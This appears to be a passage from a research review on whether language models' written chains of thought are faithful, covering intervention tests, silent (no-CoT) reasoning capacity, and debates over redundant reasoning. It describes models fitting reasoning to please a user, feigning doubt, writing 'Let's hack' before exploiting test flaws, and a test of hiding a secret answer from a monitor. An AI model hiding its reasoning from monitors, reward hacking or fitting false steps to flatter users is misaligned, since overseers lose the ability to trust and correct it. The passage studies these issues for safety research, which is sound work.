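Yu and colleagues lose this advantage when they estimate sufficiency. They set it to 1 if the full chain leads to the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, without checking whether the model would have been wrong otherwise. An idle chain then scores 1 whenever the silent route succeeds. They also assume that the original chain would lead to the right answer every time, which reduces the probability of both to one quantity:

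$$\text{PNS} = 1 - P(A_{C'} = y)$$

To estimate this for a single step, they replace the step, have a model regenerate everything after it, and repeat this several times. Another model then judges whether each new chain is sound. The new text must differ in meaning from the old, so that it can't simply restore what they removed. But it can still reach the answer by another method, and then the original step gets a low score even if the model had relied on it. Zhao and colleagues make the related criticism that the earlier steps always stay intact, so the measure covers only the necessity half of their own score.

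These weaknesses matter less for the paper's main aim of shortening chains, because redundant and idle steps can both be dropped. With Qwen 2.5 72B, one version of the method reduced the average GSM8K chain from 8.1 steps to 2.3, and accuracy rose from 90.0% to 95.8%. On AIME problems, the average fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3.

### Unlearning the knowledge in a step

Deleting a sentence from the chain doesn't remove the model's knowledge of what that sentence stated. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model itself. They trained it to assign lower probability to the content words of one step from a chain, while a second part of the training kept its behaviour steady on other text. They updated only part of the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store facts. Then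 they asked the model the question again without a chain.

Removing a fact from a model can disrupt its silent and written reasoning at once. If the fact supports the silent answer and also appears in the chain, a model that has lost it can neither use it silently nor write it down. Tutek and colleagues checked cases where the changed model gave a new answer both with and without a chain. In 67% to 94% of these cases, depending on the model and questions, the new chain supported a different answer than the original chain did.

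Tutek and colleagues tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, and counted only questions on which the original model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Unlearning at least one step changed the answer on 22% to 71% of these questions, and adding a mistake to the chain changed it on 16% to 65%. Unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. When no answer changed, they could not tell whether the unlearning had failed, the model had another valid path to the answer, or the chain was unfaithful. They therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness.

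However, they measured the answer without a chain, so the result shows whether the silent route depends on the knowledge that the chain expresses, but not whether the model uses the written words. In a common-cause model, where the same fact produces both the chain and the answer, unlearning the fact would change the answer even though the chain was idle. The method therefore tests whether a chain describes the silent route accurately, but it can't tell whether the chain's steps are redundant or idle.

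Unlearning also affects more than the step it targets. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with added controls. When asked which object refracts light, the model chose eyeglasses. Unlearning the step about eyeglasses changed the answer, but so did unlearning an irrelevant sentence about how long things take to decompose. Across four question sets, unlearning real steps changed 36.3% of Llama 3 8B's answers and unlearning irrelevant ones changed 22.1%, so only the difference of about 14 percentage points is evidence about the chain.

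The irrelevant steps had this effect even though unrelated test questions mostly kept their answers over 95% of the time. The counting method probably explains much of this, because a question counts as changed if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. With five steps and a 5% chance of an accidental change for each, about 23% of questions would count as changed. Consistent with this, the rate for irrelevant steps rose with the length of the chain. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference between real and irrelevant steps was much smaller. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative ways to reach the same answer, but they did not test this.

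Unlearning could still supply the missing half of the double intervention. A researcher could unlearn a fact until the model no longer gives its old answer directly, then ask again with the original chain of reasoning in the prompt. If the old answer returned, and an equally long irrelevant chain did not bring it back, the written reasoning would be enough to produce the answer without that fact in memory. If the old answer did not return, the result would be harder to interpret, because the training that removes the fact may also make the model less responsive to the sentence that states it. The method also suits facts better than arithmetic such as 7 times 8, which is harder to unlearn. This is partly why Tutek and colleagues chose questions in ordinary language.

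## When can a model reach the answer without writing?

Blocking the silent route makes a difference only if that route could have produced the answer. The simplest test is to stop the model from writing out its reasoning and see whether it still answers correctly. Success shows only that the answer could be overdetermined, meaning reached both silently and through written reasoning.

### Silent capacity in minutes

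In their 2026 paper *Think Fast*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured what 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), could do without written reasoning. They summarise the paper in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where "no-CoT" means without a chain of thought. They used 43 benchmarks, or sets of test questions, on subjects such as mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and hiding messages in ordinary text. They wrote prompts for each benchmark and restricted the output format so that the models could not reason in writing before answering.

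To put such different tasks on one scale, Ward and colleagues estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, a language model. They then fitted a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

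Here *b* sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes, but this estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from under one minute to about an hour. The horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with an interval of 167 to 691 days.

Ward and colleagues also measured a question's difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, needed to answer it. They had o3-mini try each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answers half the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens.

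Models' capacity has grown faster with written reasoning than without it. On software tasks where models could reason in writing, the research group METR found that capacity doubled every 182 days. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most gains since then have come from written reasoning. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that the range of problems a model can solve only by writing has widened even as silent capacity has improved.

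Some of the questions test factual recall, so the horizon partly reflects memory. But forcing a reasoning model to answer at once puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which may lower its score. Ward and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on silent reasoning. They add that some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which is when overdetermined answers can arise.

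### Questions that take several steps

Shortly before *Think Fast*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured a time horizon for mathematics in his December 2025 post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. The post also relied on human times estimated by a model, Claude Opus 4.5. A time horizon doesn't show how many steps a model can take silently. Greenblatt counted those steps in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, using questions that chain facts together.

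One two-step question is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt chose combinations that a model was unlikely to have memorised, and made sure that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
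| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on four-step problems. Gemini's figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning was hidden from him.

Much of the difficulty seems to be recalling the facts. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and over 75% of the four-step ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models can also fail to combine two facts they know when the second step falls outside the range of their training examples.

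Weaker models can struggle even when the text supplies the link between the two facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models on up to a trillion tokens and gave them what it calls arguably the simplest two-step question, which requires following a link and then retrieving a birth year. Only the largest standard models, with 8 billion parameters, did noticeably better than guessing, getting about half right. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

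### A large jump in September 2026

The *Think Fast* team tested a newer OpenAI model in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. The table gives accuracy without a written chain of thought on some of the benchmarks.

| Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Lookups of up to ten steps | 63% | 100% |
| GSM1k (grade-school word problems) | 84% | 97% |
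| GPQA-Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number grids) | 3% | 15% |

The comparison isn't exact because the team used a different prompt for Astra, which helped stop it from reasoning in writing. But the different prompt is unlikely to explain gains this large.

Whether a model can answer GPQA-Diamond questions without writing depends heavily on the model. Boppana and colleagues used the benchmark as their hard set and found that DeepSeek-R1's answer became readable only gradually as it wrote. Astra answers nearly nine in ten of the questions without writing anything, though it may have memorized some of them, since they have been public for years.

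Astra did so well on the suite that its horizon is hard to estimate. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks used, and it failed few long tasks. On the short-answer benchmarks alone, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours. The team thought this was far too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. That reduced the horizon to about 19 minutes.

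A commenter asked what evidence supported the assumption. The team replied that Astra already fails on much shorter puzzles, and that the curve isn't informative when a model passes nearly everything. The median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on the number and length of the imaginary tasks. The team's overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

A time horizon measured at a higher success rate is a better test for overdetermination, because silent reasoning has to be enough to answer the particular question. Astra's 80% horizon is only about a minute without the imaginary benchmarks and a minute and a half with them. The disputed assumption affects this figure much less, and the figure suggests that Astra's silent reasoning is reliable only on fairly short tasks.

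OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute on competition mathematics. The institute estimated Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training.

### Silent work while other text appears

Tests that demand an immediate answer can also underestimate what a model can work out silently, because a chain of thought gives it extra positions at which to compute. Filler tokens, which add positions without adding reasoning, give a rough idea of how much this could matter. *Think Fast* reports that Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points when it answered after a list of 500 counting numbers. Greenblatt's three-step results for Gemini 3 Pro also include this kind of help. The model got 34%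 right with it and 18% without it.

A model writing a real chain of thought might get a similar benefit, although it also has to use some of its computation to choose the words. Filler doesn't always help. Adding ten counting numbers lowered Astra's score by 14 points on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming.

### Tasks that still need written steps

How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether a model needs writing to do it. Astra's horizon on KenKen is about 15 seconds, while its horizon for spotting sabotage from another model's actions is over an hour. Each entry in a KenKen grid limits the others, so solving it may take many dependent steps. Spotting sabotage may take a person a long time mainly because there is a lot to read, which a model can do in parallel.

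OpenAI tested harder mathematics by choosing problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve. Astra had to solve one secretly while working on a software task, and hide the numerical answer in its code. It could solve these problems, but a monitor with access to all its reasoning and actions always detected the mathematics. Astra evidently couldn't do the work without leaving visible traces.

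*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that written reasoning still substantially improves frontier models' results in competition mathematics, science and coding. Because companies hide the models' original reasoning, the researchers gave the models a custom tool that led them to write out their intermediate steps. Astra tended to do elementary steps internally and write only the crucial ones. A stronger model may therefore leave out the lines most likely to be redundant, such as "7 times 8 is 56".

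When a model answers with an empty chain of thought, it reached the answer only silently, without a redundant written route. According to OpenAI, Astra writes shorter chains than GPT-5.6 Sol, more often leaves them empty or nearly empty, and seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words.

### Training the written steps away

Developers can train a model to get better at reaching answers without writing. In stepwise internalization, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model first learns to solve problems with full written reasoning. The training then gradually removes the written steps until the model answers directly.

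Partway through such training, the model does some of the work silently and writes out the rest, and it needs both to reach the answer. By the end, it can reach the answer silently. If someone then asked it to write out its reasoning, the steps could be redundant if the model still used them, or idle if it didn't.

### Training the answer to depend on the chain

*CASE* does the opposite. Its aim is for the question to affect the answer only through the chain:

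$$P(A \mid Q, C) = P(A \mid C)$$

An overdetermined answer breaks this condition, because the silent route lets Q affect A directly. The method trains a model on four kinds of example:

- the original question, chain and answer
- the same question with a chain that leads to a different answer, C′ and A′
- a question with a misleading hint added, Q′, but the original chain and answer
- the original chain and answer with the question missing, written ∅

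The training objective adds up four losses, each of which falls as the desired text becomes more probable:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} = &-\mathbb{E}[\log P(C \mid Q) + \log P(A \mid Q, C)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(A' \mid Q, C')] \\
&- \mathbb{E}[\log P(A \mid Q', C)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(A \mid \varnothing, C)]
\end{aligned}$$

Only the first part trains the model to write chains. The others train only the answer, so the model doesn't learn to write misleading chains. But the second part teaches it to follow a bad chain to a wrong answer. Given "7 times 8 is 46", it should answer that the product is not more than 50. This training rewards consistency over truth, a choice nostalgebraist described.

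When the trained model writes its answer, the method also stops the answer tokens from attending to the question, though the options in multiple-choice questions stay visible. The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They combined four measures of faithfulness into one score, which averaged 37% higher than the best rival method's in each case. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 74.9% against 74.8%.

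The attention mask accounts for most of this. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Answers changed by replacing the chain with dots | Answers changed by replacing the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

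Training alone hardly makes the model more dependent on its written reasoning. Applying the mask without training forces the model to use what it wrote, because it can no longer read the question.

The rows for the original model and the mask also work as a rough version of the double test for redundancy, although the paper doesn't use them that way. Replacing the chain has little effect while the question is visible but a large effect when it is hidden. If every test used the same questions, we can calculate a minimum for how often either source alone was enough. The original model was wrong on 7.8% of questions, the dots changed 4.2% of its answers, and the masked model was wrong on 6.6%. Even if these cases never overlapped, about 81% of the questions would remain, and on those the model was right with both sources, with the chain replaced by dots, and with the question hidden.

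This is good evidence that, for easy questions, either of two sources is often enough to produce the answer. However, the mask leaves information about the question in the chain's activations, a limitation noted in the paper.

Replacing a chain with dots may also confuse some models. Dots changed 54.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers on the same set even without the mask, whereas cutting its chain at different points changed only about 2% on average. On StrategyQA, dots changed 99.8% of the trained Qwen's answers. Guessing between true and false would change about half, so many of the replies were probably unusable.

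### Does reinforcement learning make steps matter more?

Most developers use reinforcement learning on correct answers rather than directly training models to depend on their written reasoning. This rewards a correct answer whether the model reaches it silently or through writing. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* argues that this training still makes individual steps matter to the answer. The table gives the paper's results on GSM8K, where necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.

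| Model | The paper's description | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General-purpose | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 8.8% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | Thinking without reinforcement learning | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking without reinforcement learning | 53.7% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Thinking without reinforcement learning | 88.7% |
| o4-mini | Reinforcement learning | 87.5% |
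| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Reinforcement learning | 91.3% |

The paper calls reinforcement learning the strongest predictor of faithfulness in its sample, but the evidence is weak. Nemotron-Ultra scores as high as the models in the reinforcement-learning group. The paper placed Grok-4 outside that group because of how it behaved, so Grok-4's low score isn't evidence about the training. DeepSeek-R1-32B is a distilled model, trained to imitate R1's outputs. Unusable replies may have inflated o4-mini's score, as its results on single steps suggested.

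The paper also cites RFEval, a 2026 study in which reinforcement learning for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. Fu and colleagues did find that such training made more tasks fit a causal chain, but mainly by making the model harder to mislead. The effects of reinforcement learning may well depend on the model and the measure.

Ability could explain some of the pattern in necessity, because a model that is less able to solve the problems has fewer ways to recover from a missing step. Nemotron-Ultra got only 43% of the GSM8K problems right, and models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters had an average necessity of 55%, far above the average for the large general-purpose models.

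How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning also varies with the task. When the researchers wrote reviews with a single clear signal, removing a reasoning step changed 3% to 18% of answers in three general-purpose models. When the reviews mixed praise and criticism, it changed 28% to 35%.

Low necessity, where removing a step rarely changes the answer, doesn't always come from an ability to answer silently from the question alone. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with a chain and 2% without one, yet removing a single step changed only 1.4% of its answers. If the 2% is right, its steps must be mostly redundant with one another. But Kimi also scored only 3% without a chain when classifying reviews as positive or negative, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers tried three ways of asking for a direct answer, and all gave 0%. This looks more like a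 failure to give a usable answer than a lack of silent ability.

The paper also proposes a training method that drops a random reasoning step and rewards the model if its answer changes. In a small trial on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average reward was −0.14, compared with −0.34 for training on correctness alone. The two methods reward different things, so the higher average isn't evidence that the answers came to depend more on the steps. The paper measures that dependence by how much the answer's probabilities shift when a step is missing, and this shift stayed at a few millionths. The paper set a safety limit of −0.05 for this measure, but the limit could not have had any effect because the measure can never be negative.

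### How common overdetermined answers are likely to be

No one has measured how often answers are overdetermined across tasks and models. What follows is an inference from the measurements above.

A model can usually answer easy questions silently, as Llama does on 81% of school science questions, so most of its answers to them could be overdetermined. They are overdetermined only if the model also uses its chain, and on the easiest questions it may not. For Astra, the fitted curve with the imaginary benchmarks gives silent success rates of about 93% on tasks that take people ten seconds, 80% on tasks that take a minute and a half, and 50% on tasks that take 19 minutes. These rates are rough upper limits on the share of overdetermined answers, because the model may leave one of the routes unused, though silent work during the chain could raise the limits somewhat.

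As questions get harder, a model stops being able to answer silently before it stops being able to answer with written reasoning. Overdetermined answers, which the model reaches both ways, should then become rarer, and the answer should depend on more of the written steps. This agrees with the trends that Boppana and colleagues and Jia and Mu found as difficulty increased. Some written steps may still be redundant with others.

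As models get stronger, they can silently answer more of the questions that once needed writing. GPT-4 answered about one in ten of Greenblatt's two-step questions without writing, and Gemini 3 Pro answered more than half, so silent reasoning could have been a sufficient second source of the answer much more often for Gemini 3 Pro. On any fixed set of questions, overdetermined answers should become more common as models improve, unless the models stop writing out their reasoning for those questions, as Astra sometimes does.

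The same reasoning applies to single steps within a long problem. A model may need its written chain to multiply two long numbers, yet be able to work out "7 times 8" silently. If someone deleted that line, the model could still fill in the result. When strong models work on hard problems, the most common form of redundancy may be single steps like this one, within a chain that the model needs as a whole.

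## Should reasoning that is real but redundant count as faithful?

When a strong model writes "7 times 8 is 56" while solving a harder problem, it probably doesn't need the line to reach its answer, but the line is true and the model may still use it. Researchers disagree about whether such reasoning counts as faithful, mostly because they want different things from a faithful chain of thought.

### Four chains

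The disagreement is easiest to see with four versions of the question "Is 7 times 8 more than 50?" In each one, the model uses both the silent route and its written reasoning, and either would be enough to produce the answer.

- In the matching chain, the model silently multiplies 7 by 8, gets 56 and compares it with 50. It writes "7 times 8 is 56, which is more than 50" and answers "Yes".
- In the two-method chain, it writes the same sentence and gives the same answer. But its silent route has only a rough impression that numbers of this size multiply to something over 50.
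- In the fitted chain, the user has remarked that the product is surely under 50. The model settles on "No" in order to agree, and then writes "7 times 8 is 48".
- In the hesitant chain, the model writes "Hmm, is it 54? Wait, 7 times 8 is 56, so yes", although it was certain of "Yes" from the start.

The matching and two-method chains look identical on the page, so a reader can't tell which one the model has produced.

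### Must the chain make a difference?

Deleting or corrupting a chain tests its faithfulness only if a faithful chain must affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the strictest version of this requirement. The chain must determine the answer, include all the relevant information from the question, and be necessary, meaning that disturbing it changes the answer. Any direct path from the question to the answer counts as a shortcut that makes the reasoning unfaithful. All four chains fail this standard because each has a direct path beside it.

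There is a good argument for requiring that faithful reasoning be necessary for the answer. A chain can look sufficient and agree with the answer every time, even though the model answers directly from the question. Someone who reads that chain for signs of trouble is then not examining the process that produced the answer.

But the requirement also rejects chains that the model uses. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* says that a changed answer after removing a step is a necessary condition for faithfulness, but acknowledges that a model that reasons through several routes would fail it. If that model's chain is faithful, the condition isn't necessary. The requirement also penalises ability. A weak model and a strong one could write the same line and use it in the same way, but only the weak model's line would count as faithful if the strong model could also reach the answer without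 it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises a related doubt about the measure that Lanham and colleagues used, which, as the title suggests, may partly reflect a model's accuracy.

Defenders of the view can require that the model use the chain, rather than that it need the chain. If the answer depends on the chain once the silent route is blocked, as in the double intervention, the chain was at least able to produce the answer. All four chains would pass this weaker test, including the fitted one, because a model that reads "7 times 8 is 48" can get "No" from it. Neither version separates the four cases, because both concern the link from the chain to the answer, and the cases differ in how the model came to write the chain.

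Jia and Mu call their measure "causal load-bearingness" rather than faithfulness, because it shows whether the chain of thought constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the computation inside the model. They write that when a model recovers from a planted error, its original chain may still have been a faithful account of its silent reasoning.

They aren't consistent about this, since they also say that on easy tasks the chain "carries no signal" for a monitor. That doesn't follow from the chain having no effect on the answer. A barometer doesn't affect the weather, but it falls before a storm because both depend on air pressure. If the same silent reasoning produces the chain and the answer, the chain can be a good guide to where the answer came from even if it doesn't affect the answer.

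Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, asks a different question, which is whether the written words, the silent computation or simply the extra computing time is the primary source of a model's reasoning. To show that it is the words, Wang would want three results from an experiment that holds computing time fixed:

- Changing a relevant written step changes the answer.
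- Extra computation without the step's content doesn't have the same effect.
- The model commits to its answer as the text develops, and not before.

A redundant chain can fail the last requirement even if the model uses every line of it. Wang concludes that researchers should study silent computation by default, except on tasks that force a model to work in writing. But when silent computation and written reasoning could each have produced the answer alone, the answer may have no primary source.

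### Is an accurate transcript enough?

In the essay on unfaithfulness, nostalgebraist argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if the answer doesn't pass through it at all. People want to know whether the chain reflects how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers can't check this directly, so they test whether the answer depends on the chain alone.

On an easy question, written reasoning can be accurate without being needed to reach the answer. The model may compute the answer in a single forward pass, in which case the written reasoning and the answer both express information it already has. Someone asked what language Parisians speak can answer "French" and explain that Paris is in France. The explanation is accurate even though the person didn't need to say it aloud before answering.

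On this view, the matching chain is faithful even if the written reasoning had no effect on the model's answer. The two-method chain is at most partly faithful, because the silent route didn't use the multiplication it describes. The fitted chain is not faithful at all. The hesitant chain is accurate about the arithmetic but not about the doubt it expresses.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives two formal definitions that differ in roughly the same way. Under its consistency-based definition, a model is faithful if the written steps C and the answer A both match the correct solution for every question Q, even if C has no causal link to A. The intervention-based definition replaces C with a step that conflicts with Q and tests whether A then follows C. The paper treats this definition as stronger because a model that satisfies it perfectly also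 satisfies the consistency definition. The consistency definition isn't quite the transcript view, however, because it compares the written steps with the correct solution rather than with the model's silent work, so a two-method chain would pass.

A transcript can look right even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when it had actually used a different method to add 36 and 59. It gave that explanation after answering, but a model could write out the schoolbook method before answering while also using its own method silently.

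The essay's strongest reason for trusting a model's written reasoning is that long calculations have to pass through it. This reason applies only when the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer, so it doesn't support trusting reasoning that is redundant.

The remaining argument is about incentives. nostalgebraist expects misleading chains mainly where training discourages a model from revealing its reasoning, and points out that language is a convenient tool for thinking. This is some reason to expect few fitted chains when nothing rewards them. It is a weaker reason to expect few two-method chains, which can arise without any incentive to conceal, just as people often do a sum differently in their heads than on paper.

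The essay also replies that other methods for understanding models have the same faults. Suppose a tool described part of a network's computation in plain English, without making the network less accurate, but was sometimes misleading. Researchers would celebrate it, the essay argues, so they shouldn't dismiss chains of thought for being imperfect in the same way. People also leave out many influences when they explain their decisions.

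### Does a chain mislead if it hides the model's confidence?

An explanation can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. If a colleague weighs four job candidates aloud after already choosing one, the listener will wrongly assume that the choice is still open, even if everything the colleague says about the candidates is correct.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by supposing that speakers cooperate with their listeners by following four maxims: say as much as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), say only what they have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner). Listeners use these maxims to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

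Boppana and colleagues apply Grice's maxims to chains of thought. Training rewards reasoning models mainly for correct final answers, and relevant, well-supported reasoning usually helps produce them, so training encourages Relation and Quality. It does little for Quantity and Manner, because it gives the model no particular reason to be brief or to mention that it has already settled on an answer. The resulting text stays on topic and is seldom blatantly false, but it runs too long and hides this early commitment. In their terms, the model is not a cooperative speaker, even if the monitor is a cooperative listener.

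Boppana and colleagues' framing describes the hesitant chain well, and DeepSeek-R1's statement that it needed to "recall the term" New World Order is a plausible real example. The framing describes the fitted chain less well. They concede that it explains less about rationalisation after the fact, which is to be expected because a model that writes "7 times 8 is 48" to please a user also breaks the maxim of Quality.

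One objection is that a chain may not be addressed to anyone. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests thinking of the chain more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as a narrative about the model's reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar view, that a chain is an "externalized computational state" and not a message. A mathematician's scrap paper may be long, repetitive and full of abandoned ideas without misleading anyone. Boppana and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they describe any cooperation by the model as incidental.

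The best reply is that people and monitors read chains of thought as explanations, whatever the model is doing. A user who takes "wait" as a sign of doubt ends up with a false belief about the model's confidence. But then the fault is partly in how people read the chains, and a warning to readers might correct it without any change to the model.

Feigned doubt is also harder to prove than it may seem. Boppana and colleagues set the threshold for a confident chain at 90% probe confidence, and they found the probe well calibrated, so a prediction at that level is wrong about one time in ten. A careful person who was 90% sure might well check again, so "Wait" may reflect a habit of checking rather than feigned uncertainty. The doubt is clearly empty only when a model is almost certain and nothing it writes could change its answer.

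### Is it enough that the chain is useful?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) judge chains of thought by what a reader can do with them, mainly catching models that misbehave. They argue that a chain doesn't have to represent the whole reasoning process to be a valuable safety measure.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in writing. It may need to, because the task takes more sequential steps than the model can do silently, or it may tend to even when it doesn't need to. Redundant reasoning gets written down only because of this tendency, which they regard as useful but not robust. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, but it is unclear how often they needed to write their plans down.

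A redundant chain is better evidence of misbehaviour than of safety. If a model writes that it is transferring money because a website told it to, that is important information for a monitor, whether or not the model needed to write it. A harmless-looking chain on the same task is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, because the model could have done the harmful reasoning silently. Korbak and colleagues say that when a model doesn't need to think out loud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but doesn't by itself give strong evidence of safety.

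METR similarly asks whether chains contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, not whether they contain everything relevant. Its experiments suggest that they might contain enough. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to score chains for legibility (roughly, how easily a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (roughly, how much of the needed reasoning is there). These are properties of the text, so a redundant chain can score as well as a necessary one. A chain skilfully fitted to an answer might also score well, and the paper acknowledges that its scores don't account for strategic behaviour by the model.

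The weakness of this approach is that a model can lose the useful habit of writing out its reasoning. On a hard task, a model that stops writing its reasoning gets worse answers, so training on correct answers should preserve some of the writing. On a task where the chain is redundant, the model's answers don't get worse if it leaves the chain out or makes it look better. Korbak and colleagues mention several pressures that could cause these changes, such as a penalty for long chains or rewards for reasoning that looks acceptable. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards, and describes the ability to monitor chains as a matter of good fortune.

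Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers keep measuring how well they can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier version if training makes monitoring harder. This is sensible advice, but each measurement shows how useful the chain of thought is for only one model at one time. It also leaves open what a reader learns from the chain about how the model reached any particular answer.

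### How the verdicts compare

| What a faithful chain must do | Matching | Two-method | Fitted | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer if removed | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Produce the answer when the silent route is blocked | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Describe the silent reasoning accurately | Passes | Fails, at least in part | Fails | Steps pass, doubt fails |
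| Not mislead about confidence | Passes if it states the answer promptly | Passes if it states the answer promptly | Fails | Fails |
| Let a reader predict or catch what the model does | Passes | Passes here, perhaps not on other questions | Passes only if the fitting is visible | Mostly passes |

A reader could catch the fitted chain in this example because 48 is plainly wrong. If the reader could not check the steps, as most people could not check the cosine of 23423, the same behaviour could go unnoticed.

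When a model has two methods for reaching an answer and writes out only one, calling the written reasoning unfaithful seems harsh, because its steps are correct and the model uses them. But the reasoning leaves out the other method, which was also enough to produce the answer.

### Unfaithful or incomplete?

A dispute over *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* is partly about this omission. In the original version, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) set four requirements for a faithful chain. Its steps must be relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the chain must disclose all the relevant causes, and the reasoning must be sound. They count a step as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer the same.

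When a model reaches its answer both silently and through written reasoning, a test that deletes the chain of thought and a test that substitutes a misleading one can disagree about whether the chain matters. In the anachronism task that Cox and colleagues used, deleting the chain rarely changed the answer, but a misleading chain often did.

Barez and colleagues illustrate redundancy with the square root of 144. A model might recall that 12 times 12 is 144, calculate the root, and match the question to similar ones, all at once. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that if someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still answers 12, the model was not relying on that step. In the November 2026 version, they say only that the step had little causal effect on the output. The later wording is better, because a model with another route to 12 would give the same answer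 even if it had been relying on the step.

The revised version still treats redundancy inconsistently. It says that steps whose removal changes little violate the requirement of causal relevance. But it also discusses latent shortcuts, where a model reaches the answer partly by a silent route that its chain omits. It says such a chain need violate only completeness, provided the written steps have a measurable effect, and calls it "lossy, not false". The two-method chain fits both descriptions, so it counts as irrelevant under the first and only as incomplete under the second, which is the better classification.

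The two versions also define a causal chain differently. In the 2025 version, a chain is causal if removing or altering it would change the output. In the 2026 version, a chain is causal if its steps have matching activations that measurably affect later steps and the answer. A redundant chain can meet the 2026 definition, but it would usually fail the 2025 one when deleted, because the output would stay the same. In both versions, Barez and colleagues consider a causal chain better than one with no effect but still short of faithful, because a faithful chain must report all the important pathways.

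In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to the original version, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that critics confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They point out that any account of a model's computation in ordinary sentences has to leave things out.

Zaman and Srivastava's evidence comes from planted hints, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". A common test counts a chain as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the chain doesn't mention the hint. In three small models, this test flagged at least 80% of the chains where the hint had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced the flagged chains with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so many of the flagged chains were affecting the answer. Some of the others may have been redundant.

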